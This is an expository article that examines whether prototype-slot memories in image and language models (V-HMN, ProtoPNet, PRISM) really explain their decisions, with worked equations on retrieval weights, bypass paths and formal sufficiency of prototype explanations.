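# Prototype-slot memories and the interpretability of neural network decisions: the claim and the evidence

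## What a prototype-slot memory is and what is claimed for it

A prototype-slot memory is a component of a neural network that stores a set of vectors and compares every input with them. Each vector, called a prototype, stands for a pattern that recurs in the training data, such as the head of a particular species of bird. Each prototype occupies a numbered slot, and the slots together form a memory bank. The network measures how closely an input matches each slot, mixes the contents of the slots in proportion to the match, and uses the mixture in making its decision.

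Designers give several reasons for building such memories, including better accuracy from small training sets and interpretability, which means roughly that a person can find out why the network decided as it did. An ordinary network spreads what it has learned across millions of numerical parameters, none of which has a meaning that a person could look up. A memory bank looks more like a reference list, because one can print which slots the network retrieved for any decision and how strongly it weighted each. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) count prototype-based designs as one of five families of self-interpretable networks, meaning networks that produce the explanation in the same computation as the prediction. They contrast these with post-hoc methods, which apply a separate explainer to a trained network.

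We can print the slots and still not know why the network made its decision. How much the slots explain about the decision depends on the mechanism.

### How a network reads its memory

A neural network computes with lists of numbers, called vectors. An image transformer, now a common type of image model, first cuts the picture into small squares, and a language model first cuts text into pieces of words. Each square or piece is a token, which a learned linear map converts into a vector. *Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method for images, in which a picture of H by W pixels cut into squares P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens, so a 32-by-32 picture cut into 4-by-4 squares gives 64. Later layers repeatedly transform these vectors, and training adjusts the layers until the final vectors separate the classes well. The vector at any stage is the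 input's representation at that stage. It might consist of 256 decimal numbers, which a person can't interpret just by looking at them.

The Vision Hopfield Memory Network, or V-HMN, makes a good worked case, because it puts a memory where most image models put some other way of combining tokens. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026), from a team at the University of Oxford and the Vienna University of Technology, gives the read operation as follows. Let $z$ be a representation of $D$ numbers and let $M_1, \dots, M_K$ be the contents of $K$ slots. The network first divides every vector $v$, whether it comes from the input or from a slot, by its own length, so that only direction counts. A hat marks the result:

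$$\hat{v} = v / \lVert v \rVert.$$

The product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The network turns the cosines into weights and uses the weights to mix the slots:

$$\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}(\sqrt{D}\,\hat{z}\hat{M}^{\top}), \qquad m = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j M_j.$$

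The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the retrieval weights $\alpha_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The retrieved vector is $m$. In high-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the variance of their cosine is only $1/D$. Without the factor $\sqrt{D}$, the scores would therefore be close together and the weights almost equal.

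For example, in a memory with three slots and $D = 16$, the factor is 4. If the input has cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with the three slots, the scores are 3.6, 2.0 and 0.4. Raising $e$ to those powers gives about 36.6, 7.4 and 1.5, and dividing each by their sum gives retrieval weights of about 0.80, 0.16 and 0.03. The retrieved vector is therefore mostly slot 1, with some of slot 2 and very little of slot 3. Without the factor of 4, the weights would be about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21.

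These weights measure how well each slot matched relative to the others, which matters if they are read as an explanation. Lowering all three cosines by 0.4, to 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, leaves the weights unchanged. A weight of 0.80 therefore means that slot 1 matched better than the other two slots, but it could still have matched poorly. A slot's weight also shrinks as more slots are added. With $D = 256$ and 2,500 slots, V-HMN's settings for small images, a slot at cosine 0.9 would receive a weight of only about 0.19 if the other 2,499 were at 0.5.

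V-HMN does not hand the retrieved vector straight to the classifier. It moves the input's own representation part of the way towards it:

$$z^{(t+1)} = z^{(t)} + \beta\,(m - z^{(t)}).$$

The step size $\beta$ starts at 0.2 and changes during training, and in most of the experiments the network takes a single step. At the starting value, the new representation is 80% the old one and 20% the retrieved vector. In the three-slot example, slot 1 therefore has a coefficient of 0.2 × 0.80, or 0.16, in the new representation, while the old representation has a coefficient of 0.80. The designers describe the difference $m - z$ as a prediction error, by analogy with theories that the brain corrects its perceptions towards what memory predicts.

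For small images, the network is a stack of six blocks, each with two memory banks. The local bank has 2,500 slots. For each token, the network compresses the surrounding 3-by-3 neighbourhood into a query vector and uses it to read the local bank. The global bank has 1,000 slots. The network reads it once per block, using the average of all the tokens as the query, and sends the result back to every token as context about the whole scene. In both branches, the block joins the old representation to the refined one and projects the pair back to the normal size. It then sums the two branches and adds the block's input through a skip connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer unchanged. Skip connections are standard, but here each one is also a bypass path, a route by which information can reach the output without passing through the prototypes. After the last block, a learned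 set of weights averages the tokens into one vector, and a linear classifier picks the class.

Six blocks with 3,500 slots each make 21,000 slots. A 32-by-32 picture has 64 tokens, so one decision involves 64 local reads and one global read in each block, or 390 reads in total. Each read produces a list of a thousand or more weights. A display that a person could take in can show only a few of these weights.

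### Slots compared with attention

Most image models of this kind, and nearly all large language models, use self-attention where V-HMN uses its memory. In the usual formula, given by Sun and colleagues, three learned linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value. A softmax over the products of queries and keys gives the weights, and the output for each token is the weighted sum of the values. The arithmetic closely resembles that of the memory read, but self-attention compares each token with the other tokens of the same input. A picture of 64 tokens therefore produces a 64-by-64 table of weights, and the network does not keep those 64 vectors when it moves on to the next picture.

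The intuitive case for prototype memories rests mostly on the persistence of their slots. V-HMN stops writing to its banks once training ends, so slot 1,417 of a given bank holds the same vector for every picture the network classifies afterwards. A person can study which inputs retrieve that slot, perhaps name it, and recognise it when it is retrieved again. This isn't possible with token 17, because its content depends on what is in that part of each picture.

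Prototype memories compete with two widely used ways of showing what a network does with an input. One is the attention map, which displays the weights an attention module uses to combine the tokens of one input, usually as bright and dark regions over a picture or as shading on words. These weights are part of the network's own computation. They indicate which parts of the input the information came from, but they don't relate the input to any stored case.

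A saliency map scores each part of the input, down to single pixels, by its estimated effect on the output. A separate procedure computes the map after training, often from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The procedure needs no special architecture, so it can produce a map for nearly any network.

### Where the contents of a slot come from

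"Prototype" has several meanings, and what a person can hope to see in a slot depends on which kind of prototype it holds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) already complained in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that the word was overloaded. Grounding, which is how close a prototype is to the representations of real training examples, is the useful measure for distinguishing these meanings.

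In its standard form, V-HMN fills its slots by copying the representations of training images into the banks as the images pass through the network. Every class gets the same number of slots, and once a class has filled its share, the newest vector overwrites the oldest. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, each block has 250 local and 100 global slots per class. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the designers use larger banks of 5,000 local and 3,000 global slots, which gives each class five local and three global slots per block. A copied slot clearly refers to the patch neighbourhood or picture it came from, but it stores only the vector, so displaying the source requires tracing the vector back to it.

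Other networks learn the contents of their slots freely. The vectors begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them to lower the error, as it does any other parameter. One variant of V-HMN, built for comparison, works this way. It has the same number of slots and the same read operation, but about 5.4 million more trainable parameters (21,000 slots of 256 numbers each). A freely learned vector need not lie near any real example, so it may not correspond to any picture. One can show the inputs that match it best, but a viewer then has to infer what they have in common.

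A prototype can also be a class average. Li and colleagues cite the prototypical networks that Snell, Swersky and Zemel proposed in 2017 for learning from very few examples. These networks use the mean of a class's example vectors as its prototype. V-HMN's comparison also includes a version that keeps one running average per class in each bank, so that ten slots replace 2,500 on CIFAR-10. An average has a clear meaning, "typical of this class", but it does not correspond to any single example. Li and colleagues note that a picture reconstructed from such an average will not generally resemble a natural image.

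These constructions were all competitive with one another in accuracy in V-HMN's tests, so accuracy alone gives a designer little reason to prefer slots that a person can read.

A compromise is to learn the vectors freely and then replace each one with the nearest vector from a real training image. ProtoPNet is the best-known network built this way.

### ProtoPNet step by step

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, grew out of a problem with an earlier network by Li and colleagues. That network compressed a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers, measured its distance to 15 learned prototypes, and classified it by a weighted sum of the distances. To show what a prototype looked like, they passed it through a decoder, a second network trained to turn the 40 numbers back into a picture. To keep the results sensible, two terms in the training objective pulled every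 prototype towards at least one training example and every training example towards at least one prototype. This worked on digits, but *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder failed to produce realistic images when the training data were natural photographs. ProtoPNet therefore has no decoder, and its prototypes stand for parts of an image instead of whole images.

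Their main test was to identify 200 species of bird. A convolutional network, an older type of image model that slides small filters across the picture, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each of the 49 vectors describes roughly one region of the photograph. The network also holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, each the same length as one grid vector. For a prototype $p$ and a grid vector $\tilde{z}$, the similarity score is

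$$\log\!\left(\frac{\|\tilde{z} - p\|_2^2 + 1}{\|\tilde{z} - p\|_2^2 + \epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors coincide. The score is large when the distance is near zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, which scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

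Each prototype yields 49 scores, one for each place in the grid. These scores can be enlarged to the size of the photograph to form a heat map of where the match is strong. The network keeps only the highest of the 49, so a prototype's final score is the strength of its best match anywhere in the picture. For each species, a last layer multiplies the 2,000 final scores by learned weights and adds them up. For a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, the match between the bird's head and a prototypical head scores 6.499, and the match for the wing scores 4.392.

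Training runs in three stages. In the first, the convolutional layers and the prototypes are trained together while the last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other. Besides the classification error, the objective includes terms that favour images having a region close to some prototype of their own species and being far from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector found in any training image of the same species. The third stage trains only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero, to discourage reasoning by elimination ("it is this species because it does not look like that one").

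Projection lets Chen and colleagues show a prototype as a piece of a photograph. They take the training image that supplied the vector, compute the prototype's heat map on it, and crop the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of that map. The viewer sees the crop beside the matching region of the new photograph, with their similarity score, and takes the display to mean that the region looks like the crop.

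ProtoPNet differs from V-HMN in ways that affect the explanation. It has no softmax across prototypes, so each prototype's score does not depend on the others' scores. It also retrieves no vector. The last layer receives only similarity scores, and no path bypasses the prototypes. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of this family of models, gives three reasons people call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, but the third depends on what training produces and has to be checked.

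### From associative memory to language models

The same idea came to V-HMN from research on associative memory. John Hopfield, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, introduced his associative memory network in 1982 (Europhysics News, 2025). When given a damaged version of a pattern it has stored, such a network settles towards the original. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) describe storing and retrieving information as the fundamental job of associative memory, and note a surge of interest in it over the past few years. A 2020 paper by Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues helped prompt that surge. According to the V-HMN paper, it gave Hopfield networks continuous values and, in theory, exponentially large capacity and single-step retrieval, and turned them into a layer that fits into an ordinary deep network.

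Sun and colleagues put a layer of this kind into an image transformer. Their Associative Transformer has 32 to 128 slots. During training, it updates each slot by blending in a little of the tokens that the slot attends to, and it freezes the slots afterwards. It keeps self-attention and adds the memory, whereas V-HMN replaces self-attention between tokens with the memory.

In 2026 prototypes appeared in language models trained to predict the next token, and two designs show how loosely prototype models can resemble one another. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces self-attention with 32 freely learned vectors, or prototypes, per layer, each of which controls a channel. Earlier tokens write into the channels whose prototypes they resemble, and the current token reads from the channels whose prototypes it resembles. It retrieves a running average of earlier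 tokens in the same text, so the prototype serves as the channel's address, not its content. Yordanov and colleagues report that the channels come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman".

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, leave the transformer as it is and put the prototypes at its output. Their model, PRISM, exists in sizes from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. It takes the final representation $z_t$ at each position, computes its cosine with every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the $k$ largest. The scores for the next token then split into a sum:

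$$\ell_t = W r_t + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}_t} a_{t,i}\,(W p_i).$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that converts a representation into a score for each word piece in the vocabulary, $a_{t,i}$ is the cosine for prototype $p_i$, and $\mathcal{K}_t$ is the set of selected prototypes. Each prototype has a fixed signature $Wp_i$, the list of word pieces that it makes more or less likely. The residual $r_t$ is the part of $z_t$ that the selected prototypes do not reproduce, and it also goes to the output, through a bypass path.

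PRISM's training objective reuses the two pulling terms that Li and colleagues had used for digits. Ley and colleagues chose not to add a projection step like ProtoPNet's. They argue that a position in a text has one observed next token but usually stands for a distribution of possible ones, so a cluster centre represents it better than any single example does. As a softer check on grounding, they report the cosine similarity between each prototype and its nearest real token representation, which averages between about 0.94 and 1.00.

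### The claim and the four questions inside it

In a comparison with self-attention, the V-HMN paper claims that a persistent bank of explicit slots enables "interpretable slot activations and prototype-token alignments". A slot activation is a retrieval weight, and a prototype-token alignment is the pairing of a token with the slots it matches most strongly. The paper makes a stronger claim elsewhere, that prototype activations "directly expose the memory patterns supporting each decision". An appendix more cautiously advises treating retrieved prototypes as "inspectable retrieval traces rather than complete class-level rationales", because the network pools information from all tokens before it classifies. "Interpretable" can therefore mean that a reader can see what the memory returned or, a much stronger claim, that a reader can see why the network chose the class.

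Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the decision. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, ask for something like both. They say a description must be simple enough for its user to understand and must also match the model's internal reasoning, since otherwise it has no value. An explanation can have either property without the other. A display that sets one bird's head beside another is highly plausible even if the network matched the blurred leaves behind them. A printout of all 2,500 weights from one of V-HMN's local reads is perfectly faithful to that read, but a person can learn almost nothing from it.

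The claim breaks into four questions, and a good answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

1. Can a person read what a slot holds? For a copied or projected prototype there is at least a training image to look at. For a freely learned one, somebody has to work out from its best matches, or from its effect on the output, what it stands for, and it may stand for nothing in particular.

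2. Does a high retrieval weight mean a resemblance that a person would accept? The network compares vectors, and the viewer compares pictures or sentences. Hoffmann and colleagues put the requirement as an equivalence: two image patches should look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a human. It can fail from either side, with high scores for things that look unalike or low scores for things that look the same.

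3. Does the decision depend on the retrieved slots? In ProtoPNet the wiring leaves no other route to the output, although the scores could still reflect something other than what the display suggests. In V-HMN and PRISM there are bypass paths, and only an intervention, a test that removes or alters the retrieval and measures what happens to the output, can tell how much the slots matter.

4. Does the display help people more than attention maps or saliency maps do? Chen and colleagues argue that an attention map can only show which part of the input mattered, while a prototype also supplies a known case that the part resembles. That is certainly more information. Whether it makes anyone better at predicting the network's behaviour or catching its mistakes is a question about people, and one has to put it to people.

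## What the design guarantees and what it leaves open

The equations alone are enough to answer parts of these questions, and whatever follows from them holds for every input and every training run. PRISM, the language model of Ley and colleagues, has the strongest guarantee of this kind because its prototypes come at the end of the computation.

### The exact split in PRISM

A language model multiplies its final representation $z_t$ by the matrix $W$ to get a score, called a logit, for each token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. PRISM keeps these steps but treats $z_t$ as the sum of the selected prototypes, each multiplied by its activation $a_{t,i}$ (its cosine with $z_t$), plus the residual. Every logit therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each selected prototype and one from the residual. In the strongest 1.6-billion-parameter version,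 at most 32 of the 16,384 prototypes are active at any position, so each logit is a sum of at most 33 terms.

These activations are easier to read than V-HMN's retrieval weights because PRISM doesn't pass them through a softmax. An activation of 0.8 means a cosine of 0.8, however well the other prototypes match.

Each prototype's effect on the vocabulary comes from the same matrix $W$ that the model needs anyway. A more literal copy of ProtoPNet would give each prototype its own learned score for every word piece. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces and 16,384 prototypes, that would add more than 800 million parameters. PRISM's prototypes are vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the whole bank adds about 26 million.

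Ley and colleagues demonstrate the split in a small model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt says that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little", and the model must supply the next word. Of the sixteen active prototypes, P605 responds to stock phrases and supplies most of the support for "bit". Support for "help" comes mainly from P76, which favours practical actions, and P497, which favours social support. P884 raises "love", "care" and "effort". For any candidate word, a reader can look up which prototypes raised or lowered its score and by how much.

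Four terms in the training objective produce this arrangement:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{REC}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{REC}} + \lambda_{R_1}\mathcal{L}_{R_1} + \lambda_{R_2}\mathcal{L}_{R_2}.$$

The first is the ordinary error in predicting the next token. The second is the average squared length of the residual, so lowering it makes the prototypes account for more of $z_t$. The last two are the clustering terms:

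$$\mathcal{L}_{R_1} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_t a_{t,i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{R_2} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i a_{t,i},$$

where $T$ is the number of token positions in a training batch. $\mathcal{L}_{R_1}$ pulls each prototype towards the token representation that matches it best, and $\mathcal{L}_{R_2}$ pulls each token representation towards its best prototype. Without these two terms the model would still learn vectors that are useful for rebuilding $z_t$, but those vectors need not lie near anything in the training data.

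The parts add up to $z_t$ by construction, because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over. They would still add up if someone replaced the prototypes with random vectors, so the exact split is no evidence that the prototypes matter. The total is always $Wz_t$, which is what an ordinary transformer with the same final representation would compute. Evidence that the prototypes matter has to come from how much they contribute to the logits, which depends on training.

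Ley and colleagues similarly say that a dominant residual would mean the model was relying on information outside the prototypes. In their models trained on web text, the residual reconstruction error is between about 0.06 and 0.09, which they describe as small. Even a small residual can determine which word the model favors when the prototypes support two words almost equally. PRISM makes this visible because the residual's contribution to each word appears as a separate term.

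The split fully explains the step from $z_t$ to the logits, but not how the model arrived at $z_t$. In the largest version, 48 transformer layers compute $z_t$, and they are as opaque as those of any other language model. Two models could conceivably reach the same $z_t$ in the Timmy story, one by representing that the object is broken and the other by completing a familiar phrase. Both would produce the same list of prototypes with the same contributions. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM exposes only the final interface, and they propose putting prototypes inside the transformer so that one could trace which earlier prototypes activated the later ones.

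Their training does change the last few layers. In the small stories model, they tested how well the similarity of two tokens' internal representations predicted how many output prototypes the tokens would share. The score rose from 0.718 at layer 10 to 0.939 near the output, compared with 0.296 to 0.597 in an ordinary model. The organisation of the late layers therefore fits the prototypes, but it is still unknown why particular tokens end up close together.

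### When many slots share the weight

V-HMN has its memory inside the network, and its reads are much less sparse. Its small-image version uses vectors of 256 numbers, so the factor $\sqrt{D}$ in the softmax is 16. If one of the 2,500 local slots has a cosine of 0.5 with the input and the others have a cosine of 0, the matching slot has a score of 8, and $e^8$ is about 2,981. The other 2,499 slots contribute 1 each, so the matching slot's retrieval weight is 2,981/5,480, or about 0.54. If ten slots match at 0.5, each has a weight of about 0.09.

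These figures and the other V-HMN calculations below come from putting hypothetical cosines into the formula in *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition*. They are not measurements from that paper.

Setting the background scores to exactly 0 overstates the matching slot's weight. Cosines between random directions in 256 dimensions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/16, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1. The exponential function raises the contributions of slots with positive scores more than it lowers those of slots with negative scores, so the background total grows by a factor of about 1.65. The single matching slot's weight then falls from 0.54 to about 0.42.

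Dilution is probably worse within a class. On CIFAR-10, each local bank has 250 slots per class, and many of them may hold similar content. If all 250 automobile slots matched an input at 0.5 and every other slot stayed at 0, each would have a weight of about 0.004, and a display of the top ten would cover 4% of the total. The 250 slots together would have 99.7%, so it would be fair to conclude that the read returned automobile content, but misleading to single out one stored car as the thing retrieved.

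An unusually good match can still stand out from the other slots of its class. If one automobile slot matched the input exactly, with a cosine of 1, and the other 249 stayed at 0.5, its weight would be about 0.92. At a cosine of 0.8, its weight would be only about 0.33. A few slots can therefore represent a read well or poorly, depending on the weights for that input, and a display that omits the total weight of the slots it shows can hide this difference.

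### One stored pattern or a blend

Much of the theory of what such reads return comes from work on Hopfield networks. In the continuous version that Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in 2020, retrieval means moving a vector $\xi$ downhill on an energy surface. For stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_K$, the energy is, up to a constant,

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta\, x_j\cdot\xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi.$$

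The first term is low when $\xi$ matches a stored pattern, and the second keeps $\xi$ from growing without limit. Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature that sets how sharply the network favours the best match (V-HMN's papers use the same letter for a step size). Setting the gradient to zero gives the update

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \operatorname{softmax}_j(\beta\, x_j\cdot\xi)\,x_j.$$

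This has the form of attention, with $\xi$ as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. Standard attention uses $1/\sqrt{D}$ for $\beta$. V-HMN uses $\sqrt{D}$ because it first scales the vectors to length 1, which makes their dot products much smaller. The retrieval weights are therefore a kind of attention weight, so doubts about whether attention weights explain decisions apply to them too.

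The temperature $\beta$ helps determine whether the read returns one pattern or a mixture. Sun and colleagues note that in their own memory layer, a reconstructed token can settle at a single stored pattern or at a "metastable" state that mixes several. They also list tuning $\beta$ on larger datasets as an unsolved difficulty.

The number of stored examples and their similarity to one another also matter. *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models* (Cowsik and Sriram, 2026) analyses a memory whose patterns form a family tree. Each pattern is a string of binary values, and each child copies its parent with a fraction of the values flipped. The network receives and stores only the leaves, which stand for individual examples. Their ancestors stand for general concepts, such as "boot" or "footwear". The paper examines which patterns are stable, meaning that retrieval started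 at the pattern stays there.

In one worked case, the tree has seven levels and each child differs from its parent in a quarter of its values. With a branching number of 6, only the leaves are stable. At 15, patterns at every level are stable, including ancestors that nobody stored. At 60, only the root is stable, because similar examples interfere with one another. Storing more examples makes individual examples harder to recall unless the network also becomes sharper.

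Cowsik and Sriram found a similar progression with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They stored black-and-white versions of the pictures and started retrieval from an ankle boot. With a very sharp memory or few stored pictures, the network returned the original boot. As they lowered the sharpness, it returned a generic boot, then a generic shoe and finally an almost blank pattern. The generic boot and shoe emerged from the overlap of many stored examples and were not themselves in the memory.

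This theory's thresholds do not carry over to V-HMN, because the theory uses a polynomial where V-HMN uses a softmax, and it lets retrieval run until it settles, whereas V-HMN usually takes one step. V-HMN can still retrieve a blend, because its retrieved vector is a weighted average by construction. When 250 similar slots share the weight almost equally, the network retrieves something close to a class average, and a display of the best-matching training images does not show that average.

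### Different weightings, the same retrieved vector

The later layers of V-HMN receive the retrieved vector $m$ but not the weights that produced it, and different weights can produce the same vector. For example, if four slots lie at the corners of a square, equal weights on either pair of diagonally opposite corners produce the centre of the square.

The general case is a matter of counting equations. To produce a given $m$, the weights have to satisfy one linear equation for each of its $D$ coordinates, and they also have to add up to 1. That makes $D + 1$ equations in $K$ unknowns. For V-HMN's local bank there are 257 equations in 2,500 unknowns, which leaves at least

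$$2{,}500 - 257 = 2{,}243$$

independent directions in which the weights can change without changing $m$. The weights also have to stay non-negative. A softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives a valid weighting. The global bank, with 1,000 slots, has at least 743 such directions.

By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $D$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $D + 1$ of those points. So for every local read in V-HMN, some set of 257 or fewer slots could have produced exactly the same vector, with all the other slots weighted at zero.

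The problem arises when slots outnumber dimensions, so it need not affect a small memory. Sun and colleagues typically store patterns of 32 numbers each, which a linear map then expands to token size. With 32 slots, the equations do not imply any redundancy. With the 128 slots they use for pictures of pets, there are at least 95 free directions.

The formula gives exactly one list of retrieval weights for each input, and that list accurately describes the read. Removing a heavily weighted slot would generally change $m$. However, the later layers do not respond to slot 17 as such, because any other weighting that produced the same $m$ would have exactly the same effect on them.

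It is also unclear how different the alternative weightings would look to a person. If they mostly exchanged weight between near-duplicates, the ambiguity would hardly matter. On CIFAR-10, an exact exchange will usually involve more than one class, because the 250 slots of a single class are too few to be redundant in 256 dimensions. But the amount exchanged between classes could be tiny, and it can't be determined from the dimension count.

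### Routes around the memory and the encoder before it

The retrieved vector is only one of the things that V-HMN passes on. After a single refinement step, a block joins the old representation $z$ to the refined one and applies a linear projection. If $A$ and $B$ are the two halves of that projection, the result, apart from any constant term, is

$$Az + B\big[(1-\beta)z + \beta m\big] = \big[A + (1-\beta)B\big]z + \beta B m,$$

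where $\beta$ is now V-HMN's step size. The block's skip connection then adds its original input as well. Training adjusts $A$, $B$ and $\beta$, and nothing in the equations stops it from making $\beta B$ almost zero. The memory would still produce a neat list of retrieved slots for every picture, but the decision would barely depend on them.

The same could happen with a large $\beta B$ if the retrieved vector hardly varied between inputs. For instance, flat retrieval weights would return the average of the whole bank for every input, which carries no information about the picture. But a small contribution from memory can change the class if it points in the right direction. We therefore can't infer much about the memory's influence on the decision from the step size's starting value of 0.2.

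ProtoPNet has no such bypass path, but it shares another limitation with V-HMN and PRISM. All three compare prototypes with the output of an encoder, the layers that turn the raw input into a representation. In V-HMN's sixth block, that representation has already passed through five other blocks, each with its own memory and bypass paths. A strong match there shows that the earlier blocks placed the new input near a stored one, but not whether they did so because of the object's shape, its colour or the background.

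Even with every bypass path after the prototypes closed, one can know exactly how a similarity score affects the decision and still not know what made the score high.

### What sparse retrieval repairs

Letting fewer slots contribute is a fairly direct remedy for dilution and non-uniqueness. A designer can sharpen the softmax, so that the best match gets more of the weight, or keep only the $k$ best matches and set the other weights to zero, as PRISM does.

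A strict limit usually makes the weighting unique as well. Two different sets of 32 prototypes contain at most 64 vectors between them. In the 1,600 dimensions of PRISM's largest model, 64 vectors are normally linearly independent, in which case two different weightings cannot produce the same sum. Near-duplicates would still make some weightings hard to distinguish in practice, but the limit would remove the thousands of exactly equivalent alternatives.

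The limit has to be low for the explanation to be readable. Most of PRISM's smaller models trained on web text keep 256 of 8,192 prototypes, so a full account of one logit can have 257 terms. But lowering the limit leaves more to the residual, as Ley and colleagues found in their tests on children's stories. A cut-off can also make a display unstable. In the example with 250 equally good automobile slots, negligible differences in cosine would determine which slots appeared if only the top ten were kept.

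Clustering losses address grounding. In the stories model, adding them raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token representation from 0.18 to 0.99, with almost no drop in prediction quality. They also make it easier to trace a prediction to the training examples behind it. Ley and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting, in which the choice of prototypes and their activations stay fixed while the prototype vectors change slightly.

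Their result concerns the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves as parameters change. For the reconstruction and clustering terms, it splits into a separate block for each prototype and a shared part built from

$$G_A = \sum_t a_t a_t^{\top}.$$

This matrix records which prototypes are active together across the training data. Two prototypes that are never active at the same position do not interact directly in the Hessian. Stronger clustering shrinks the shared part relative to the separate blocks, so a training example affects a prediction mainly through the prototypes they have in common. This structure lets Ley and colleagues store a short record for each training position and search those records about 470 times faster than a standard attribution method could score the same data.

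The proof covers small movements of the prototypes with everything else fixed. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that removing a training example and retraining would also change the transformer that decides which prototypes become active. Sparse retrieval and clustering improve the memory's part of the explanation, but they leave the encoder opaque and, in PRISM, the residual path open.

### How many prototypes guarantee a class

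A short list of prototypes invites the reader to take it as a sufficient reason for the decision. For ProtoPNet one can check this mathematically, because its last layer is a weighted sum. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, call an explanation correct if every input that fits it receives the same class. Let $v$ be the picture that needs explaining, $c$ its predicted class, $f$ the encoder and $\kappa$ the whole network. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ imposes a condition $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$ on the encoder's output, and it is sufficient when

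$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \phi_{\mathcal{E}}\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

The usual ProtoPNet display implies a condition of this kind. It shows the scores of the $k$ most active prototypes, so a reader can infer that no other prototype scored higher than the lowest score shown.

Soria and colleagues show with an invented example how this can fall short. A network with five prototypes has to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. For one picture, the prototypes' scores are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The 8 is for a royal penguin's beak, and the 3 is for an emperor's yellow neck patch. After the last layer multiplies the scores by its weights, "royal" wins by 115 to 47. A display of the top prototype indicates that the picture contains a royal beak.

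A second picture has scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak is still the most active prototype at 8, so the same explanation fits. But the emperor's features are much stronger, and "emperor" wins by 137 to 115.

Their simplest algorithm adds prototypes to the explanation in order of activation. After each addition, it compares the predicted class with every rival class, assuming the worst case for the prediction. Prototypes in the explanation keep their known scores, and each of the others takes whichever value between zero and the current ceiling most favours the rival. The algorithm stops once the predicted class wins every comparison.

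In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough to guarantee the decision. The second, the neck patch, scores 3, so none of the remaining prototypes can score above 3. In the worst case, "royal" then gets 95 and "emperor" gets 81. The neck patch is evidence for "emperor", the losing class, but it completes the guarantee because its score limits how much more evidence for that class there could be.

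A second algorithm uses the geometry of the representations. It records exact distances between particular image regions and particular prototypes. By the triangle inequality, a region's distance from one prototype limits its distance from all the others. The algorithm adds region-prototype pairs until those limits guarantee the class, then tries removing each pair in turn and keeps only those required for the guarantee. A variant uses intersecting spheres instead of the triangle inequality. None of these methods requires the computationally demanding external solvers that formal verification often uses.

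Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many prototypes the first algorithm needed on average. CUB200 contains images of the 200 bird species used in the original ProtoPNet work, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Prototypes allocated | Needed on average | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
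|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

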